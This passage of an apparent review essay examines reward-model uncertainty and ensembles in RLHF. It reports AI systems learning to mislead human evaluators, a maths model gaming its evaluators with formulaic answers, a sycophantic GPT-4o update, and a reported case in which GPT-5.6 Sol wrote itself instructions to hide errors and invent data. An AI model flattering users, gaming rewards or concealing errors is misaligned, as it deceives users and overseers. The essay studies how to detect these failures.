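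Asking for reasons seems to work better. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each label. Later they reviewed their own labels and explanations and one another's. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.35 at first. It rose to 0.50 once the researchers removed the labels that annotators rejected when reviewing their own work, and to 0.69 with peer review.

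Some of the second increase is probably automatic, because removing labels that the other annotators reject is bound to raise agreement with those annotators. Annotators' rejections of their own labels are better evidence of error. But annotators missed a lot when they reviewed their own work. For "neutral", only the annotator's peers rejected the label in 92 of 153 cases.

### More time, facts or argument

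People's quick judgements can become less reliable as a chatbot learns to win their approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by having people evaluate chatbots before and after reinforcement learning. In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, with the help of a chatbot's answer and supporting argument. The researchers compared their choices with the verdict of three to five other people who had no time limit. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and the researchers checked their decisions against an average of 34 automatic tests.

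The reading task used two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's evaluations of arguments about such passages. The programming task rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked programs.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
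|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, evaluations of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely improved. In the second row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss. They used the full three minutes on the reading task and slightly more time than before on the programs, so they weren't making less effort. After training, they were also more often completely confident in wrong answers to the reading questions.

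People working without a time limit labelled the training data for the reward model in the second row, so careful labels did not prevent the problem. The comparison of quick and careful judgements also needs to be repeated after training, because a comparison made before training would have understated how often people accept wrong answers.

People sometimes rate a chatbot's help before they know how things turned out. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks for a rating after a chat and again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation for a trip the chatbot helped to plan. In two weeks, eight participants had 182 recorded conversations, and 71 of these led to a follow-up. Ratings of trust and relevance changed most, and most changes in trust were downward. The participants said this was because they had checked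 sources and looked at their options again. The sample is very small, but the participants gave reasons for their changed ratings, which repeating the question alone would not provide.

*RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the outcome before asking for feedback, so that ratings depend less on people's own predictions, which the chatbot may have distorted. For example, a man who had rated a debt plan could see what he would still owe after a year and then rate the plan again. The quality of his second judgement would depend on the quality of the simulation.

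Argument has less predictable effects. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions about little-known scientific and technological developments before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group finished nine points higher but had started ten points lower, so some of its gain may be recovery from an unusually low start. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate worked better than a single adviser on disputed claims about COVID-19, but the gain was 15.2 points for people who held mainstream beliefs and 4.7 for sceptics.

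So the effect of extra information depends on who supplies it and on what people believed before. Both experiments used factual claims, which let the researchers tell whether an argument had informed or misled people. When people change their minds about a question of values, researchers can't tell from the change alone which of the two happened.

### Considered judgement as the standard

The main argument for using considered judgement as the standard is that it removes errors people themselves disown. A rater who learns about the interest and switches to the corrective answer has rejected the earlier choice by their own standards, without anyone imposing different values on them. Many people want AI to meet this standard. *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning* (2026) reports a survey about self-driving cars and kidney allocation in which over 25% of respondents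 called it essential that an AI decide much as they would "with sufficient time and information", and another 25% called it very desirable.

One objection is that people's considered judgement depends on who informs them, as the debate experiments suggest. Another is that reflection may have no single endpoint. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement by a person's preferences at a chosen time, and choosing a later time can change the verdict. The man with the debt plan might be glad of the blunt answer after a week but wish for some encouragement after a month. More thought does not always settle a question either, since people in the kidney study spent longest on the answers that differed from their usual ones.

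These objections seem to me to matter much less when a checkable fact changes the answer. Any competent adviser would mention the interest on the debt, and the amount is the same whoever mentions it. But the objections matter a great deal when the question is whether feeling competent is worth a slower repayment, because one adviser might dwell on pride and another on security.

Researchers can test whether considered judgement is a usable target for a given comparison by having different advisers inform different raters and by varying the delay before asking again. If the raters' choices are similar, the target is usable. If they differ, there may be no single correct value for the reward model to estimate, and its uncertainty about value should arguably be high.

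### Does uncertainty predict revision?

A reward model's uncertainty should be more useful if it is high for the judgements that people later revise. To test this, a researcher would record the uncertainty for each comparison and then collect quick choices from raters. After a delay, half the raters, picked at random, would answer again. The other half would first get the relevant facts and more time. If the uncertainty predicts these revisions, the informed raters should change their answers more often than the others mainly on comparisons where the uncertainty was high.

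The researcher also has to compare cases with the same predicted split, because close calls flip more often whatever the model's uncertainty. Suppose the model gives the flattering answer a 70% chance of being chosen in every case. The table shows invented flip rates for comparisons with low uncertainty and two possible results for those with high uncertainty.

| Comparisons | Flips on a plain repeat | Flips after an explanation | Extra flips |
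|---|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty | 15% | 20% | 5 points |
| High uncertainty, if it tracks revision | 15% | 35% | 20 points |
| High uncertainty, if it tracks only unsteadiness | 30% | 35% | 5 points |

Without the plain repeat, the last two rows would look the same. The test would also be affordable. With about 900 independent judgements, split evenly among the four groups (low or high uncertainty, with or without an explanation), it would detect the difference between 5 and 20 extra points about 80% of the time.

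No published study appears to have run this test on a reward model's uncertainty. Keswani and colleagues came closest. They used each person's answers to other questions to estimate how close a call each repeated question would be, and answers to the closer calls were less stable. But participants received no new information between sessions, and the estimate measured how near two scores were, not how well the scores were known. The *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* data include 75 repeated judgements, which would allow a small trial with plain repeats, but the paper excluded them from both training and evaluation.

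Raters' own confidence is a baseline for such a test that is easy to collect. Carro and colleagues found that people who were less confident at the start gained more from debate. An ensemble's standard deviation would have to predict revisions better than raters' stated confidence does. That might not be hard on the outputs of a trained chatbot, given how confident Wen and colleagues' evaluators became in wrong answers.

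The information must also come from a source independent of the model under test. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes an experiment in which people check facts with or without help from an AI model. The model judges each sentence 50 times, and its confidence is the share of valid verdicts that match the most common one. If researchers used that confidence to predict which ratings people revise, the predictions might succeed simply because people defer to the model when its confidence is high.

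A reward model that passed would be more uncertain where this information changes these raters' choices. For anyone who equates value with considered judgement, such changes are much closer to value error than mismatches with held-out labels are. The ensemble in the debt example would probably fail, because its members gave the flattering answer similar scores, yet most raters who preferred that answer would switch once they understood the interest. But the test can detect only mistakes that the extra time and information reveal. If the advisers had also overlooked the interest, few raters would have changed their minds, and the same confident score would have counted as a success.

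## Failures found under optimisation and in deployment

Asking people again can expose mistakes only in the responses someone chose to show them. Optimisation helps find the responses worth showing. A developer trains a chatbot hard against a reward model, or keeps the highest-scoring of many responses, and then reads the results. If a response scores highly but is plainly bad, the developer checks whether its uncertainty estimate was high.

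This method works without a general account of human values because it uses only responses that are bad under any reasonable account, such as a maths solution that presents a wrong answer as correct. It can't settle disputed cases, such as whether the man with the debt plan should get the praise he wants.

### One failure against many successes

A developer who subtracts a penalty for uncertainty relies on the general claim that responses with a high score and low uncertainty are good. A single mistake on which the reward models confidently agree is a counterexample. It can't be dismissed as one of the failures expected from a 95% interval, because the expected rate of one in 20 applies to a random sample of responses, whereas optimisation favours responses on which the estimate fails.

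Suppose one in 1,000 of a chatbot's responses is a bad one that every reward model in an ensemble scores above all the good ones. Someone who checks 300 random responses has a 74% chance of finding none of these, in which case the ensemble's uncertainty estimates will look excellent. With best-of-64 sampling, about 6% of prompts will have at least one among the candidates, and the ensemble will pick it. With 12,500 candidates, the most that Coste and colleagues drew, the failure rate rises from the original 0.1% to nearly 100%, even though the reward models haven't changed.

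A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. If the developer reads 300 responses from the optimised chatbot and sees no confident mistakes, the rate of such mistakes is probably below 1%. But this applies only to that chatbot, those prompts and that amount of training, and more training might introduce new mistakes. The developer also has to recognise the mistakes. In the timed reading task described earlier, evaluators accepted up to 70% of a trained chatbot's wrong answers.

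### Twenty-five reward models

In the founding study of this kind, *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested whether reward models that look interchangeable on held-out data remain so under optimisation. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The copies differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

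The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without contradicting them. The first two used human preference labels. For the third, the reward came from models trained to judge whether one text follows from another.

The 25 models had nearly identical accuracy on held-out data, so a developer who saw only these results would have no reason to prefer one model to another. At the largest size, accuracy averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, 69.2% on helpfulness and 91.3% on factual consistency, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.8 points.

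The reward models' scores diverged when one model was used to select outputs. In one test, a language model wrote 64 summaries of each Reddit post, one of the largest reward models picked the best, and the others scored its choice. Randomly chosen summaries scored 0.67 on average. The selected summaries averaged 2.88 from the reward model that picked them, 2.63 from reward models with the same pretraining, and 2.35 from those with different pretraining. Using larger models did not eliminate the gap.

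Evaluation models that share the picker's pretraining can miss much of its error. Judged by models with different pretraining, the picker overrated its choices by 0.53 points, but models that shared its pretraining would have revealed only 0.25 of those points. Bai and colleagues had earlier used one reward model for training and a second, trained on separate labels, for measurement. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this may have understated the problem because both models had the same pretraining. The 0.53 is probably an underestimate too, because all 25 models learned from the same labels.

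Reward models with different pretraining also made different choices. Given 16 summaries of a post, two of the largest models picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared pretraining and 40% if they didn't, compared with 6% by chance. During reinforcement learning, the reward models' rankings of the responses agreed less and less, especially when the KL penalty was weak. This is encouraging for ensembles, since the spread of their scores should grow as a chatbot moves away from the training data.

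### What the ensembles prevented

Eisenstein and colleagues then combined five reward models at a time, which differed either in pretraining seed or only in fine-tuning seed. With the largest models and 64 candidate summaries, a single reward model's choice beat an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time. Averaging over five fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and over five pretraining seeds to 90.0%. This supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion about shared pretraining.

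Reinforcement learning is a harder test because it moves the chatbot much further from where it started. The table gives results for the helpful assistant with the smallest reward models. Each figure is the average score that a larger reward model gave the trained chatbot. The weight on the KL penalty, β, falls from left to right, so optimisation gets stronger.

| Reward used in training | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.025 |
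|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 1.43 | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

The values in every row fall in the last column, so no ensemble eliminated overoptimisation here, although pretraining ensembles, whose members had different pretraining, lost much less. With larger reward models, pretraining ensembles did not fall on this measure. Overall, the results are still less favourable than those Coste and colleagues got from artificial labels.

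Most of the benefit came from averaging, and the uncertainty estimate contributed little. Subtracting the standard deviation helped the fine-tuning ensembles under the strongest optimisation but hurt the pretraining ones, and the same happened on Reddit summaries. It also lowered the pretraining ensemble's best-of-64 result from 90.0% to 89.5%. If the spread had been reliably larger for responses whose average score was wrong, subtracting it should have helped. This comparison is fairly direct and does not favour the estimate, although the weight of one standard deviation may have been a poor choice and there is only one figure per setting.

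All these scores came from a larger T5 model trained on the same preference labels, so it could share the smaller models' errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a second judge, the general-purpose model PaLM 2, which was not trained on those labels. They prompted it to pick the better of two responses, eight times in each order, and took the majority verdict. Because of the cost, they did this only for the largest reward models.

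PaLM 2 also rated the ensembles above single models. But under reinforcement learning, its ratings showed more cases in which quality fell as the chatbot moved away from its starting point. The ratings from the judge trained on the same labels had not shown all of this decline. PaLM 2 was not fully independent either, because the helpful assistant was a small version of PaLM 2. The researchers read the trained models' responses themselves, but no other people judged them.

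### Habits that every member rewarded

The researchers found five habits in that reading that the ensembles did not prevent. They tracked these habits while training one language model against the ensemble's mean and others against each member alone.

In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained a list. The share rose to roughly 50% in models trained against the ensemble, and in models trained against three of its five members individually. Training against the ensemble also doubled the length of Reddit summaries and of the longest stretch of text they shared with the post, although raters had shown only a slight preference for longer summaries and for copying. News summaries got shorter and lost their numbers with every member of the ensemble, which left fewer details that could contradict the article.

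Some of these habits are better counterexamples than others. Leaving the figures out of a news report is a clear fault, and so is the wordy reply, reproduced in the paper, that never answered the user's question but got a positive score from every reward model shown. Lists are a harder case, because each list might suit its question even if a chatbot that answers half of all questions with lists is tiresome. A reward model scores one response at a time, so its low uncertainty could be justified for every list without revealing that the chatbot overuses them.

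The curves show that members shared these preferences, but not how large the standard deviation was for those responses, and five positive scores can still be far apart. The habits are therefore strong evidence against relying on an ensemble's average, and somewhat weaker evidence against relying on its uncertainty estimate.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failures to extrapolation. Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may continue the same trend. Suppose each member adds about one point for every extra 100 characters in a summary, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between members. For a summary 300 characters longer than usual, the mean rises by 3 points and the standard deviation by 0.3. The mean minus one standard deviation therefore rises by 2.7,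 and it keeps rising as the summary gets longer.

The variance penalty that Hahami and colleagues derived would eventually stop this, because variance grows with the square of the distance. With β = 0.1, a summary with L hundred extra characters gains L − 0.05L² points. The gain peaks at 1,000 extra characters, enough to turn a two-sentence summary into a long paragraph.

### Four evaluators and a wrong answer

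Five copies of one model may inevitably share tendencies, so it matters whether models from different developers do too. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small language model to solve grade-school maths problems without giving it the answers. An evaluator language model read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". In the first experiment, the model being trained was its own evaluator, and its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as with training on the true answers.

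With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. Solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer over and over, or asserted that it was the only logical conclusion. Evaluators tended to accept such solutions.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and fixed models from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. These had much more varied origins than five seeds of T5. Averaging smoothed the reward curve but did not prevent the collapse. The average reward kept rising as accuracy on the maths problems fell, because the model had found templates that most of the evaluators scored highly even when the answers were wrong.

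Averaging logarithms already lowers the reward sharply when one evaluator dissents. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 95% and the fourth gives it 5%, the average reward is −0.79, which is worse than if all four had given it 50% (−0.69). A single firm dissenter should therefore have kept a template's reward low. The reward rose anyway, which suggests that dissent was mild, at least towards the end. The experiment shows that averaging over varied evaluators isn't enough. But Rentschler and Roberts published only the average, with no measure of how far the evaluators disagreed, so we can't tell whether a penalty on their spread would have caught the templates early.

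Giving the evaluator a few correct answers worked better than adding more opinions. When its prompt included the correct answer for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, or about one problem in each training batch, accuracy declined only slightly. This remedy requires an outside measure of quality, which arithmetic has. For advice about debt or a quarrel with a friend, the nearest equivalent would be a small set of careful human judgements, which might contain the same mistakes as quick ones.

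### The bound that the simulation supplied

Methods that discount uncertain rewards need confident mistakes to be rare or small. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* turns this into an inequality. If Δ is the gap between the reward the system learns from and the true reward, the paper assumes

E[|Δ|] ≤ f(σ_m, σ_h),

where σ_m is the disagreement within an ensemble, σ_h is the disagreement among annotators, and f is some function that increases with both.

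As written, this assumption rules out almost nothing. If no error is larger than 100 points, the function f = 100 + σ_m + σ_h satisfies it, whatever the uncertainty estimates are. The assumption is informative only if f must be small when both uncertainties are small. It then implies that models and annotators never agree on a large error, which a search under optimisation can refute by finding such an error.

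The paper uses the assumption to justify its method but does not test the assumption. In the main experiment, an agent crosses a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Some squares are traps, which add 4 points to the reward the agent receives but lower its true reward. Three simulated annotators report the true reward with random noise added. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on every square for the first annotator and 0.3 on every square for the second. For the third, it is 1.0 on traps and 0.2 on all other squares.

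The researcher therefore programmed the annotators to disagree where the reward was wrong. On these figures, their typical disagreement is about 0.61 on a trap and 0.22 elsewhere, so the level of disagreement nearly identifies the traps. The text describes one annotator as consistently tempted by the traps, but the published formulas centre all three annotators' ratings on the true reward, so none of them is biased.

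A fairer test would have all three annotators overrate the traps in the same way. With the paper's settings, the method divides an action's estimated value by 1 + σ_m + σ_h. If we ignore ensemble disagreement (σ_m), the programmed disagreement between annotators (σ_h) cuts a value of 4 to about 2.5. If the annotators all reported 4 with noise of 0.1, the value would fall only to about 3.6. According to the limitations section, real feedback contains biases and fatigue, which random noise does not reproduce.

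In a more informative comparison from the paper, discounting by ensemble disagreement alone cut trap visits from 16.2 to 4. Discounting by annotator disagreement alone cut them to 9, and using both cut them to about 0. Nobody had programmed the ensemble to disagree about traps, so its disagreement was of some use. But the paper also reports that this disagreement tends to shrink as the agent becomes familiar with its surroundings, while the annotators' disagreement about the traps persists. The error in the reward doesn't shrink with familiarity, so a bound that relied on the ensemble alone would fail with enough training, even in this small world.

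### A flattering update that passed its tests

Commercial chatbots undergo far more optimisation than any of these experiments applied, and millions of people read their output. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the update came to be released.

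The update had passed the company's offline evaluations, which covered maths, coding, chat and personality. In A/B tests, the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release had said that it felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. The company weighed their impressions against the positive results and released the update.

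The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that users were complaining by the weekend. The chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called the model's personality too sycophantic and annoying. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, so it changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

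In its early assessment, OpenAI attributed the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One of the changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The A/B tests also included these ratings among their measures. Because the chatbot was tested partly on the immediate approval it had been partly trained to win, a good result was weak evidence that the training had gone well. The T5 judge in the earlier study had the same weakness.

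OpenAI did not say in its account whether it had estimated reward uncertainty, so the episode is not evidence that an ensemble, or any other method of estimating it, was confidently wrong. It does show that several measures can all favour a model that its users reject within days.

Several reward models trained on the same thumbs ratings would probably have agreed that users like agreeable answers, which was true. Comparing the thumbs signal with the main reward signal might have been more useful. If the main signal had been limiting sycophancy, it must have scored some flattering responses lower than the thumbs signal did, but combining the signals in a weighted sum hides that difference. A developer could record the gap between the two signals for each response and inspect the responses with the largest gaps. This would have drawn attention to flattery even if nobody had thought of sycophancy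 in advance, but it would also have flagged every harmless difference between what users like and what the main signal rewards.

### Disclosures from 2026

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. After GPT-5.1 came out, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed the mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included in a check of its verbal habits. Across the datasets in OpenAI's audit, the "Nerdy" reward favoured responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" over other responses to the same task in 76.2% of cases.

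The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so goblins came up at about 78 times the rate in other responses. Training also spread the habit to responses without the personality. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested the model for coding.

OpenAI says that no failing evaluation or spike in a training metric revealed the habit, and that one little goblin in an answer can be charming. As with lists, the reward may have been roughly right about each playful answer, and the fault appeared only across the answers as a whole. OpenAI's account also gives no uncertainty estimate for the reward. Even a perfect estimate of the error in each score could have been low for every answer, so to catch such a habit, developers would have to compare how often words and formats appear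 before and after training.

The most serious of these disclosures concerns deception. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. A Turkish news report, TRT Haber's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol'un hatalarını gizlemek için talimatlar yazdığını açıkladı*, describes the case of GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks too long for its working memory, the model writes summaries so that it can continue later. During reinforcement learning it began to include instructions in these summaries to conceal errors, such as to be transparent only when asked, and in some cases to invent missing historical data.

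OpenAI judged that misleading answers had earned higher rewards in training, which was a reward error under almost any account of value. A monitoring system detected it on 9 July 2026, 40 days after the training run had ended. The behaviour appeared in 2.15% of GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries and 0.27% of GPT-6 Astra's. The company found no harm to users. TRT Haber mentions no uncertainty estimate for the rewards.

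Developers could still run the missing check on failures like these. For the GPT-4o update, they would need responses to the same prompts from the flattering version and the restored one, and an ensemble of reward models trained only on data from before the release. Among responses with similar average scores, they would test whether the ensemble's spread was larger for the flattering ones. If it was not, the uncertainty estimate would have missed a failure that users spotted over a weekend. They would also need to compare any increase in spread with the spread for earlier updates that caused no trouble, because it might rise with every change of style.

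## What can be proved about errors that every measure shares

Members of an ensemble often make the same mistakes, as the T5 reward models did when they all rewarded lists. Experiments alone can't settle whether a better statistic, computed from the same scores, would have detected those mistakes. Afrin and Shihab prove that no such statistic could have detected them without outside information or further assumptions. They start by splitting each reward model's error into a part that all the models share and a part specific to that model.

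### Shared and individual errors

Suppose several reward models score a response of quality q. The score from model j is

r_j = q + c + u_j,

where c is the error that all the models make and u_j is model j's own error. Both vary from response to response. (The full version adds a constant for each model and prompt, which makes no difference to which response to a prompt gets the highest average score.)

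The average score of J models is q + c + ū, where ū is the average of the individual errors. Subtracting this average from one model's score leaves u_j − ū, so the quality and the shared error both drop out. Disagreement, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, therefore depends only on the individual errors. If all these errors are independent and the individual ones have equal variance,

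expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u),

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

The table applies the formulas to two ensembles of four reward models.

| | Mostly shared error | Only individual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Var(c) | 1 | 0 |
| Var(u) | 0.25 | 1 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Variance of the average score's error | 1.06 | 0.25 |

A developer who penalises disagreement would put more trust in the ensemble with the shared error, because its members disagree a quarter as much, even though the variance of its error is more than four times as large.

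Choosing the highest-scoring of K responses favors those that this error overrates. For normally distributed errors, Afrin and Shihab prove that the average score of the chosen response exceeds its quality by at most √(2v log K) in expectation, where v is the variance in the last row of the table. With 64 responses, the limit is 1.4 points for the ensemble with only individual errors and 3.0 points for the one with the shared error.

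Adding more models shrinks Var(u)/J but leaves Var(c) as it was. If the errors of two models have an average correlation of ρ, J models reduce the error as much as

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones would. In the ensemble with the shared error, ρ is 0.8, so the four models are worth 1.2 independent ones, and no number of models would be worth more than 1.25.

Real evaluators fall between these extremes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.206 among ten language-model judges on 1,133 pairs from RewardBench, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. On a set of safety comparisons, they were equivalent to 2.9. Changing the model family, the prompt or the training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. In Afrin and Shihab's audit, four reward models from three model families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent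 ones. The RewardBench estimate of 3.5 may be too high, because an error there means a departure from the benchmark's label, so a mistake that the judges share with the labels isn't counted.

### Why the scores can't reveal the shared error

The proof takes one line. Let h be any function that gives each response a number, with an average of zero over the responses to a prompt. Add h to the quality of each response and subtract it from the shared error:

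(q + h) + (c − h) + u_j = q + c + u_j.

Every score stays exactly the same, although the quality of the responses has changed.

In the debt example, the ensemble's average score was 2.0 for the flattering answer A and 1.6 for the corrective answer B. Those may be the true qualities, or A may be worth 1.0 and B 2.6, with every model overrating A by one point and underrating B by one point (h is −1 for A and +1 for B). The chatbot should give answer A in the first case and answer B in the second, but the ensemble would produce the same scores in both.

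Any quantity that a developer computes from those scores, such as the standard deviation or the minimum, is then the same too. Adding models or prompts doesn't help, because the same substitution works for any number of them. In this respect the problem is harder than the one Bengs and colleagues identified with single labels, which a second label per comparison could avoid.

The proof's weak point is that it lets h be anything. A developer who knew that reward models share errors only about length could rule out most choices of h. CARE, a method that Afrin and Shihab tested, uses assumptions about the structure of the errors to separate quality from shared influences without any correct labels. In their test, an ensemble of five reward models picked one of 32 solutions to each of 120 maths problems. The ensemble picked a correct solution to 11 problems with CARE, 12 with a plain average,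 and 13 with a penalty for disagreement. Only 44 of the problems had a correct solution among the 32, so these differences could easily be chance. With a plain average, the five models picked a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did.

Researchers who borrow statistics from psychological testing run into the same limit. One such statistic, Cronbach's alpha, measures how strongly the items on a test correlate with one another. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) concludes that answering any question about a judge itself requires either labels known to be correct or varied phrasings of its instructions. Without either, such statistics describe only the responses and the checklist used to grade them.

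### Shared errors that ordinary labels reveal

Some shared errors come from the way developers train the models and have nothing to do with the raters. Jiménez and colleagues, whose ten networks all missed the same bends in a curve, explain such errors by splitting a model's expected loss into three parts. For squared error the split is

expected loss = noise in the labels + (average prediction − true average)² + variance of the predictions,

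where the averages and the variance are over many retrainings on fresh data. An ensemble's spread estimates part of the variance. It contains nothing of the middle term, the squared bias, because an error that every retraining repeats produces no spread. The bias ends up in the estimate of noise instead, as it did with those networks.

The same thing can happen with preference labels. Suppose 95% of raters choose A, but every member of an ensemble has underfitted and predicts 60%. The epistemic estimate is zero. The aleatoric estimate is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, about five times the true figure of 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05. A developer would wrongly conclude that the comparison divides people and that the ensemble has learned their preferences well.

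Jiménez and colleagues advise developers to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds and to check for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. Held-out labels would reveal the bias here because the raters don't share the underfitting. The raters would choose A far more often than the ensemble predicted in comparisons like this one.

But the "true average" in this decomposition is the average label, so an ensemble that perfectly predicts hurried raters' choices has no bias by this definition, even if the raters would choose differently on reflection. The ensemble's estimate of its epistemic uncertainty is then a lower bound on its uncertainty about labels, and an even weaker lower bound on its uncertainty about values.

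Hoarau (2026) replies in *Can We Trust Our Models?* that an epistemic estimate can be trustworthy locally even if no method can capture all epistemic uncertainty globally. The proposed test groups cases that receive the same set of predictions from an ensemble's members. The ensemble is "epistemically calibrated" if the label frequency in each group equals the members' average prediction.

Suppose half the ensemble's members give A a 60% chance of being chosen and the other half give it 80%, so the ensemble's variance is 0.01. If raters choose A in 70% of these comparisons, the members' average squared distance from the observed frequency is also 0.01. If raters choose A in only 50%, the average squared distance is 0.05, and the ensemble's variance is only a fifth of that.

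Hoarau tried the test on artificial data and two standard collections of small images. Methods with similar accuracy got quite different results. Random forests did worst among the ensemble methods, while two methods that randomly switch off parts of a neural network did well on the harder images. Nobody appears to have applied the test to reward models.

The test is stricter than ordinary calibration, but an ensemble passes if all its members give 50% to every pair and the order within each pair is shuffled. Such an ensemble reports no epistemic uncertainty although it has learned nothing about any comparison. Hoarau also proves that if an ensemble passes, its spread adds no information about the label beyond the average prediction. A pass therefore gives developers some reason to trust the average for a group of comparisons, but it doesn't identify which predictions in the group are wrong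 or reveal a bias in the labels.

### One imperfect anchor, then two

To detect errors of that kind, a developer needs an anchor, a measure of quality from outside the ensemble. No available anchor is perfect, so Afrin and Shihab write its value as q + η, where η is the anchor's own error. Let ē = c + ū be the error of the ensemble's average score. Subtracting the anchor from that score leaves ē − η. If the two errors are independent, the variance of the difference is

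Var(ē) + Var(η).

Noise in the anchor shifts the apparent error of every model by the same amount, so it looks just like a shared error and leaves the disagreement among the models unchanged. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, adding anchor noise with a variance of 1 raised the estimate to 1.63. A developer who relied on this anchor would mistake its noise for error in the ensemble.

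A second anchor can correct this. The developer subtracts each anchor from the ensemble's score, multiplies the two differences for each response, and averages the products. With all errors measured from their averages, this gives

E[(ē − η₁)(ē − η₂)] = Var(ē) − E[ēη₁] − E[ēη₂] + E[η₁η₂].

If each anchor's errors are uncorrelated with the ensemble's and with the other anchor's, the last three terms are zero and only the quantity of interest is left. In the simulation, the estimate stayed between 0.621 and 0.623 at every noise level.

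The simulation's anchors were independent by construction, but a developer has to find independent ones. Afrin and Shihab think the method is most credible when the anchors work in different ways, such as an exact answer checker and a separate judge. They warn against calling two closely related language models independent just because they have different names.

### What the audit found

Afrin and Shihab examined two possible anchors, reward models built on Llama 3 and Mistral. Each scored eight responses per prompt from a small Qwen model. On grade-school maths problems, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.42. When at least one of the eight solutions was correct, the two models ranked a correct one first 73% and 66% of the time, respectively. On open-ended prompts, the correlation was −0.21.

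The negative figure is a serious problem for the method, because if both anchors equalled quality plus independent noise, their covariance would be the variance of quality, which can't be negative. So unless −0.21 is due to chance, these anchors violate the assumptions on open-ended prompts, where developers have no answer key and need an anchor most. The positive figure is weak evidence that the assumptions hold, because two anchors that both overrate long solutions would also have positively correlated scores.

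The cost of a guarantee is another obstacle. Afrin and Shihab derive an upper limit on the variance of an ensemble's error, and from it a limit on how much quality a developer loses by trusting the ensemble's choice. They compare two responses to each prompt so that errors affecting the whole prompt cancel out. For scores between 0 and 1, the upper limit on the variance is

estimated variance + 4√(log(1/δ) / 2m),

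where m is the number of pairs and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong.

They applied the formula to the maths problems, where an exact answer checker could serve as one of the anchors. With 80 pairs and δ = 0.025, the second term was about 0.61, while the median estimate of the variance was 0.017. In all 855 combinations of models, selection rules and numbers of candidates, the final limit was no tighter than the limit already guaranteed by the range of the scores. Reducing the second term to 0.017 would take about 100,000 pairs.

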